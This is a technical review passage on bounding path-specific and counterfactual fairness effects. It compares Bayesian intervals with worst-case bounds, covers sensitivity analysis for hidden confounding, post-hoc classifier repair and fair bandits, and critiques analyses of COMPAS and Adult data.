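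Rho and colleagues present their method as an advance on algorithms by Nabi and Shpitser and by Wu and colleagues, which they say assume a linear model. This is wrong about Wu and colleagues. The paper Rho and colleagues cite, on bounds for counterfactual fairness, doesn't need linear equations. Wu and colleagues' paper on PC fairness explicitly makes no assumption about whether the data come from linear or non-linear functions. Its programme is linear in the population share of each type, which doesn't restrict how one variable influences another.

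### How the prior affects the interval

When the data determine an effect, the prior matters less as records accumulate. Otherwise, even unlimited data would only restrict the effect to a range, and the prior would still determine how probable each value in that range is.

We can see how much the prior matters in the hiring kite. The effect there was 0.036 − 0.3q₂, where q₂ is the share of people who would have long experience only as women, and the data allowed any q₂ from 0 to 0.3. With unlimited data, two priors that look reasonable give quite different results:

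| Method | Interval for the effect |
|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | −0.054 to 0.036 |
| 95% interval, all combinations of the four shares equally likely beforehand | −0.052 to 0.034 |
| 95% interval, prior that favours roughly equal shares | −0.022 to 0.013 |

The last row uses a Dirichlet prior with all parameters set to 10. Rho and colleagues' sampler uses the same kind of prior. All three rows use the same data, but at a tolerance of 0.05 the first two intervals are inconclusive, while the third suggests that the decision is fair.

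*The Causal Marginal Polytope for Bounding Treatment Effects* (2022) makes the same point in general terms. With unlimited data, a Bayesian interval always lies within the worst-case bounds and is sometimes much narrower, so one shouldn't read it as an estimate of those bounds. Rho and colleagues explain their 95% interval as covering 95% of the models that could have generated the data, but there are infinitely many such models, so the percentage is meaningful only relative to a prior.

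They suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case. This is closer to what Wu and colleagues compute, but a model that the prior makes very unlikely may never appear among 4,000 samples.

### The COMPAS audit

Rho and colleagues applied the sampler to scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They reduced each variable to two values, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high and more than two prior offences as a long record. They asked how race, age and sex affect the chance of a high score.

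For age, they calculated two path-specific effects of changing from under 30 to over 30:

| Path | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Directly from age to score | −0.0043 to 0.0983 |
| Through the number of prior offences | 0.0513 to 0.2426 |

The second result means that being over 30 raises the chance of a high score by 5 to 24 percentage points through prior offences, presumably because older people have had more time to acquire a record. The direct effect is probably positive, but its interval includes zero.

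This is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline finding of a negative direct effect of age, which comes from an interval of −0.2354 to 0.0009. That interval covers only people in one age group, whereas the path-specific effect covers everyone. Both can be right only if the direct effect is close to zero or has opposite signs in the two groups. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether COMPAS directly favours older or younger defendants.

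The direct and indirect effects of race were both exactly zero because the chosen graph has no causal path from race to the score, not because the sampler estimated them to be zero. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference to find graphs consistent with the statistical dependences in the data, then narrowed these down using background knowledge. Nabi and Shpitser, by contrast, analysed COMPAS records with a graph in which race influences both prior convictions and reoffending. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery algorithm could produce a different graph. Their method can combine results from several graphs, but they used only one for each attribute.

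Rho and colleagues report a spurious effect of race of between 23 and 28 points. If race has no causal influence on the score, the spurious effect is the observed gap between Black defendants and others, which was 25.4 points. This gap can be estimated from the data alone, so the interval reflects sampling error, not uncertainty about counterfactuals. Rho and colleagues describe the effect as the change in a non-Black person's chance of a high score if that person had been Black, but in their own graph that change would be zero. The gap may still be unjust, as they argue, but it isn't a path-specific effect of race.

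The results for sex were less stable than those for race or age. The interval for the indirect effect ran from −0.0581 to 0.1738, and the sampler converged less easily.

### When the graph is only partly known

The race result depended on a few arrows being absent. We often can't tell from data alone which way an arrow points, or whether it exists. If religion and region are associated, for example, people's religion may influence where they move, or the region where they grow up may influence their religion. Both graphs can fit the same data, so discovery algorithms often return a partly directed graph, with arrows where the direction is the same in every candidate graph and plain lines where it differs.

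One could calculate bounds for every candidate graph, then take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, but the number of candidates can grow faster than exponentially with the number of variables. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives a shortcut for counterfactual fairness, which counts every path. This criterion depends on which variables A influences. The paper's method, CF-ICG, sorts variables into those A definitely influences, definitely doesn't influence, and may influence. This requires only the part of the graph around A and some tests of statistical independence.

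If the known facts about a person include nothing that A influences or may influence, the data determine the counterfactual probability. Otherwise, CF-ICG goes through each possible set of variables influenced by A and sets those variables to their most and least favourable values. In the example with religion as A, it would calculate bounds both with region held fixed and with region free to change.

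Su and colleagues tested these bounds on simulated data with 20 variables, for four groups of people:

| Group | Lower bound | Upper bound | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.446 | 0.186 |
| 2 | −0.098 | 0.188 | −0.055 |
| 3 | −0.023 | 0.232 | 0.211 |
| 4 | −0.102 | 0.197 | 0.146 |

All four intervals contain the true effect. At a tolerance of 0.05, the true effects are unfair to every group, but the bounds show this only for the first group. The intervals are also probably wider than necessary, because CF-ICG takes extreme values without using the data on how often A changes the mediators. Wu, Zhang and Wu's bounds for counterfactual fairness do the same.

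CF-ICG can also adjust a predictor's outputs to keep the bounds within a tolerance. On the Adult data, this lowered Su and colleagues' measure of unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043, and accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. The true graph for these data is unknown, so they picked one of the candidates at random and measured unfairness as if it were correct. The results therefore assume that the true graph is among the candidates, which this experiment can't test.

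Extending the method to path-specific effects would require knowing more than which variables A influences. If sex influences both education and occupation, and only the influence through education is fair, the verdict can depend on whether education influences occupation or the reverse. The partly directed graphs in CF-ICG also assume there are no hidden confounders. Fast Causal Inference allows for them, but when several graphs remain, Rho and colleagues give each the same weight and pool the samples. An effect that is large in only one of many graphs could then fall outside the 95% interval, even if that graph is the true one.

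## Limited hidden confounding and predictors trained on bounds

Bounds that allow for every possible hidden confounder are often one unit wide, and narrower bounds usually assume that there are no hidden confounders. Sensitivity analysis instead assumes that hidden confounding is no stronger than a stated amount, calculates how much the unfair effect could vary, and repeats the calculation for larger amounts.

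### Correlated unobserved terms

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, express the strength of hidden confounding as a correlation. In their main example, a law school predicts first-year results from applicants' earlier grades (M) and admission test scores (L). Race (A) influences both, and grades influence test scores. An unrecorded factor, such as family support, could also raise both grades and test scores, which would make their unobserved terms correlated.

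An invented linear version shows what such a correlation can do. Suppose a regression that ignores hidden confounding gives

M = −A + U_M

L = −A + M + U_L

and the leftover variation in the two equations has the same spread. Suppose also that we judge the direct influence of race on test scores unfair but accept its influence through grades. The regression puts the unfair effect on test scores at −1. But if the true unobserved terms have a correlation of p, the regression has credited some of the hidden cause's influence to grades, and the unfair effect is really

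−1 − p/√(1 − p²).

| Largest correlation allowed, in either direction | Unfair effect on test scores | Total effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.3 | −1.31 to −0.69 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1.58 to −0.42 | −2 |
| 0.71 | −2 to 0 | −2 |

The unfair effect disappears only if the correlation is about −0.71. To conclude that the effect exists, we would have to argue that no hidden cause pushes grades and test scores in opposite directions that strongly. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend making this kind of argument by choosing an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the smallest correlation that could produce it, and asking experts in the field whether such a correlation is plausible.

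Their own procedure measures counterfactual fairness, which counts every path:

1. It fits a model with independent unobserved terms and trains a predictor on the terms inferred for each person.
2. It fits a second model with the correlation fixed at p and uses this model to generate each person's counterfactual record.
3. It puts the counterfactual record through the first model and compares the new prediction with the original one. The average squared difference is the unfairness.

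With more than two features, there are too many combinations of correlations to try them all, so Kilbertus and colleagues use a gradient search to look for the worst combination within the limit. They applied this version to a survey of British health service staff, with three measures of satisfaction as the features.

In the law school data, unfairness rose as soon as p moved away from zero and then changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the model caused the initial rise. The linear example suggests that more of the measured unfairness may come from imperfect fitting. In that example, the hidden cause changes how we divide the effect of race between the paths but leaves the total at −2, so their measure would be zero for every p.

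They also found that ordinary predictors, trained without regard to fairness, did worse at every correlation. But they scored the ordinary predictors by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's, not by comparing each person's actual and counterfactual predictions, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

### A limit on the odds

Kilbertus and colleagues consider hidden causes that link features to one another but not to A. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) considers hidden confounders that link A to the decision, to a mediator or to a background variable. In one of its examples, a bank must not let immigrant status affect its estimate of an applicant's credit risk. Race may influence both immigrant status and credit history, but it is often missing from the data because various countries forbid lenders to record it.

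Their strength parameter, Γ (gamma), limits how much we could learn about A from the hidden confounder. For a person with a given recorded background, learning the confounder's value may multiply or divide the odds that A = 1 by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a 50% chance of having A = 1 could become anything from 33% to 67%. The mediator and the decision each have their own parameter, Γ_M and Γ_Y.

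Suppose an employer makes offers to 60% of men and 45% of women, and we want to know how these women would have fared as men. Under the limit, any hidden type of applicant can be at most Γ times as common among women as among men, and at least 1/Γ times as common. This gives the following ranges:

| Γ | Share of these women who would get offers as men | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
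| 1 | 60% | 15 |
| 1.2 | 52% to 67% | 7 to 22 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 73% | −5 to 28 |
| 2 | 30% to 80% | −15 to 35 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −45 to 55 |

The last row shows another interval one unit wide. The interval first includes zero when Γ reaches about 1.4, so a fairly weak hidden confounder could account for the whole gap.

For path-specific effects, Schröder and colleagues rewrite each nested counterfactual as a sum of terms that involve only one intervention. They bound each term in a similar way and combine the results to bound the direct, indirect and spurious effects.

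They suggest two ways to choose Γ. Someone who knows the field may be able to argue that the hidden confounder is no stronger than a recorded variable, or some multiple of it. Otherwise, one can raise Γ until the interval includes zero and report that value. In the employer example, if learning an applicant's region changed the odds that they are a woman by a factor of 2, a reported value of 1.4 would be weak evidence of unfairness. The comparison can't rule out a hidden variable stronger than any recorded one.

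Even a large Γ doesn't cover every kind of confounding, because none of the model's three hidden confounders links the mediator to the decision. At Berkeley, for example, the model would leave out unrecorded qualifications that influenced both department choice and admission.

### Training against the worst case

Schröder and colleagues also train predictors with these bounds. A neural network minimises its prediction error subject to

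max(|upper bound|, |lower bound|) ≤ γ

for each of the three effects, where γ is the tolerance. The program's own formula replaces the unknown rule for the decision, so only Γ_M is needed. During training, the algorithm recalculates the bounds from the current predictions and penalises the network when they exceed the tolerance.

They compared this approach with two alternatives on simulated data with a hidden confounder of A and Y. The bounds on the effects, averaged over five runs, were:

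| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Constraint that assumes no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Worst-case constraint | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came from having any constraint at all. The worst-case version improved the direct effect by about 0.05 more than the ordinary constraint did, but under the ordinary constraint this effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs.

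Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders in an American survey of inmates. An ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the constrained network predicted similar lengths for both. Similar predictions do not prove fairness along each path, and the true effects are unknown. The constraint applies only to group averages.

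### Repairing a finished classifier

Wu, Zhang and Wu's 2019 paper on counterfactual fairness uses bounds to repair a classifier after training. The repair replaces the classifier's prediction Ŷ with a new decision Ỹ. For each combination of inputs, it chooses the probabilities

P(Ỹ | Ŷ, inputs)

that give the fewest expected errors while keeping the bounds for every group between −τ and τ. The errors and the bounds are both linear in these probabilities, so this is again a linear programme. It works with any classifier, and it assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

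With a tolerance of 0.05, Wu, Zhang and Wu obtained these results on new records from the Adult data:

| Predictor | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, support vector machine | Fair to every group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 77.2% | 77.4% | No |
| Uses only variables that sex doesn't influence | 66.9% | 66.9% | Yes |
| Uses inferred additive noise terms | 73.9% | 77.2% | No |
| Repaired | 69.5% | 69.4% | Yes |

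For one group, the repair moved the bounds for the logistic regression from [0.304, 1.000] to [−0.016, 0.049]. But the repaired predictor lost about three quarters of the accuracy that the unrepaired one had gained from variables that sex influences.

This is because the gap between the bounds equals the difference between the highest and lowest chances of a good decision across all values of the mediators. If both bounds must lie between −0.05 and 0.05, those chances can differ by at most ten percentage points. People of the same age must therefore receive nearly the same predictions, whatever their education, marital status and type of employer. Tighter bounds from response-function variables would let the program make more use of this information.

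These accuracy figures can't be compared with Chiappa's for the same dataset. In the usual version of the Adult data, predicting a low income for everyone is correct about 76% of the time. This rule also treats everyone alike, so the repair should have produced it if it were equally accurate here. The proportion of low incomes in Wu, Zhang and Wu's version was presumably different.

On simulated data, the repair raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 60.4% to 62.5%, probably because the repair can treat each combination of inputs separately, which logistic regression can't. It lowered the accuracy of the support vector machine from 65.8% to 62.5%. The true effects after the repair were 0.049, 0.049, 0.000 and 0.048 for the four groups. Three of these are just inside the tolerance because reducing them further would have lowered accuracy.

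### Searching for the worst causal model

At the end of the PC fairness paper, Wu and colleagues propose combining this kind of repair with their tighter bounds. This would be a min-max problem, in which the inner step finds the causal model that fits the data and has the largest unfair effect. The outer step chooses the repair that keeps both this effect and the prediction errors small.

The two searches depend on each other, because changing the repair can change which causal model is worst. The effect is linear in the repair's probabilities when the causal model is fixed, and linear in the population shares of the different types of person when the repair is fixed. If the facts about the person don't include the decision, the standard technique of duality can replace the inner search with additional linear inequalities. The problem then becomes a single linear programme, though it may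 still be very large.

Like the scheme Wu and colleagues proposed, Schröder and colleagues' training method computes the bounds in an inner step and trains the predictor in an outer one. But it computes the bounds with formulas instead of a search, and it requires the user to choose a limit on hidden confounding.

Hu, Wu and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the PC fairness paper, later worked on the inner search for continuous variables, where the number of response rules is infinite. *A Generative Adversarial Framework for Bounding Confounded Causal Effects* represents each rule by the parameters of a neural network. A generator produces distributions over these parameters, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the resulting data from the real data. The generator is trained to make the two hard to distinguish while making the average causal effect as large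 or as small as possible.

This removes the need to divide age or income into categories, but the search may miss the most extreme causal models, which would make the interval too narrow. Hu and colleagues also don't use the bounds to train a fair predictor.

### Recommendations that learn as they go

Some programs learn while making decisions. An online shop recommends an item to each customer, records whether the customer buys it, and adjusts its later recommendations. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, because the program has to balance trying new options against repeating those that have worked well.

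*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2021) requires that a customer's expected benefit would differ by no more than a tolerance τ if their sex were different. In each round, the algorithm estimates this difference for every available item, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses only among the items whose total is within τ.

If sex influences other facts in the customer's profile, the data don't determine the difference. Huang and colleagues therefore adapt Wu, Zhang and Wu's formula to bound the expected benefit by giving those facts their least and most favourable values. However, their algorithm uses the single estimate with its margin instead of these bounds. The margin shrinks as more customers arrive, but the bounds would not shrink to a single value.

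Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 rounds of simulated email advertising. At a tolerance of 0.1, the same method without the fairness requirement made 3,473 unfair recommendations, and the fair version made none. Tightening the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the fair version's regret, the total benefit lost compared with always choosing the best option, from 314 to 392. They also prove an upper limit on regret that grows to infinity as the tolerance approaches the unfairness of a known safe policy.

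### The chance that a decision would change

Instead of limiting an average effect, Chikahara and colleagues try to limit the probability that changing A along the unfair paths would change a person's decision at all:

P(Y(a along the unfair paths, a' elsewhere) ≠ Y(a')).

They call this the probability of individual unfairness. If it is zero, the program is fair to everyone. But the data may not determine this probability, even when they determine the average effect.

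Suppose a program would accept 10% of applicants if everyone's A were at its baseline, and also 10% if A were changed along the unfair paths. The average effect is zero, but the program might accept the same people in both cases or two entirely different groups. The probability that an applicant's decision would change could therefore be anything from 0% to 20%.

Medical trials have the same problem, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) studies the share of people whom a treatment leaves worse off, either directly or through a mediator. In one example, the direct path harms half of the population and helps the other half, and the indirect path does the reverse, but the treatment as a whole harms nobody.

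If there is no hidden confounding, the data give the distribution of each nested outcome separately but not how the outcomes go together in the same person. Let U be a person's outcome with the change along the chosen path and V their outcome without it, with higher values being better. Write F_U(t) and F_V(t) for the shares of people whose outcomes are at most t. If 50% of people would score at most t with the change and only 30% without it, at least 20% must drop from above t to t or below. Extending this reasoning to every t gives the Makarov bounds, which for continuous outcomes are

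max [F_U(t) − F_V(t)] ≤ P(U < V) ≤ 1 − max [F_V(t) − F_U(t)],

where each maximum runs over all values of t and counts as zero if it is negative. No narrower bounds are possible from the two distributions alone. Yan and colleagues narrow them by calculating them separately for people with the same background and then averaging.

In a simulation, the direct path harmed 41% of people even though the average direct effect was positive, and the bounds on that share were 22% and 45%. The indirect path harmed 22.3%, with bounds of about 18% and 80%, so even exact bounds can leave the extent of harm almost unknown.

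Yan and colleagues also reanalysed Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that adults' mental health improved on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer worsened mental health for at least 27% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty, counting those who became only slightly worse. Because the experiment did not randomly assign the poverty of the neighbourhoods where people lived, the estimate assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both that poverty and mental health.

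The paper is about treatments, and Yan and colleagues distinguish harm to individuals from fairness, which they describe as concerning disparities between groups. That description doesn't fit path-specific counterfactual fairness, which can apply to one person. But harm still differs from individual unfairness, because a decision that changes in a person's favour is included in the probability of individual unfairness but is not harm.

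### A penalty that favours uniform decisions

Chikahara and colleagues deal with the unknown probability by penalising an upper bound on it. If p and p' are the shares of people who would receive a good decision with and without the change, the bound is

2[p(1 − p') + p'(1 − p)].

This is twice what the probability would be if the two decisions were independent. It requires only the two shares, which can be estimated without assuming any particular form for the equations.

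When both shares are 10%, the formula gives 36%, although the probability can't exceed 20%. The formula gives zero only if both shares are 0% or both are 100%, so that everyone receives the same decision. The penalty therefore pushes a program toward accepting almost nobody or almost everybody, as well as toward treating people fairly. The sharpest bound based on these two shares would have the same effect, since it is still 20% in this example.

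Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too severe. In practice, they give the penalty a limited weight and report accuracy similar to that of Chiappa's method. But with a limited weight, the bound may stay well above zero, where it no longer guarantees that few people experience unfairness.

### The price of a worst-case guarantee

The hiring kite from the section on linear programming shows how much information a worst-case guarantee can cost. The employer may consider experience but not last salary. Suppose a program makes the offers. A high last salary raises the chance of an offer by 20 percentage points for applicants with short experience and by 70 points for those with long experience. The designers want the unfair effect on women's offers to be at most 0.02 in size. These are the largest differences that last salary could then make, with priority to applicants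 with long experience:

| Requirement | Short experience | Long experience |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original program) | 20 points | 70 points |
| Fair on average, if nobody would have had less experience as a man | 11 points | 70 points |
| Fair on average, by the linear programme's bounds | 11 points | 33 points |
| Fair on average, by the looser bounds from 2018 | 0 points | 8 points |
| Fair to every applicant, whatever the hidden confounders | 2 points | 2 points |

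If nobody would have had less experience as a man, the unfair effect doesn't involve applicants with long experience, so the reduction from 70 to 33 points only makes the program lose information about them. If some people would have had less experience as men, the reduction may prevent a real unfair effect. The data can't show which is true, so a program that guards against the worst case has to make the reduction either way.

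In the last row, any applicant's last salary might have been either high or low if their sex had been different. The program must therefore almost ignore last salary, which is little better than deleting it from the record.

Wide bounds can force such changes even when the decision is already fair. For one group in Wu, Zhang and Wu's simulated data, the true effect was within the tolerance but the bounds extended beyond it, so a repair based on the bounds would still have to change the decisions. Designers who can defend a limit on hidden confounding, or an assumption about people's careers, can keep more of the information, but their guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.
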